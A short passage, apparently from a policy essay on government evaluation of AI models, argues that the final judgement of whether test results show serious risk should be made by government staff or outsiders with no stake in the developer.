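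They don't work when someone has to decide whether a result amounts to a serious risk. That person has to know the model, its safeguards and the planned release, and there is no sample of known answers to check the judgement against. A government should therefore be strictest about ties at this last step, and use only its own employees or outsiders with no stake in the company. This step needs far fewer people than writing and grading hundreds of questions, so a shortage of experts is a much weaker excuse for allowing ties.
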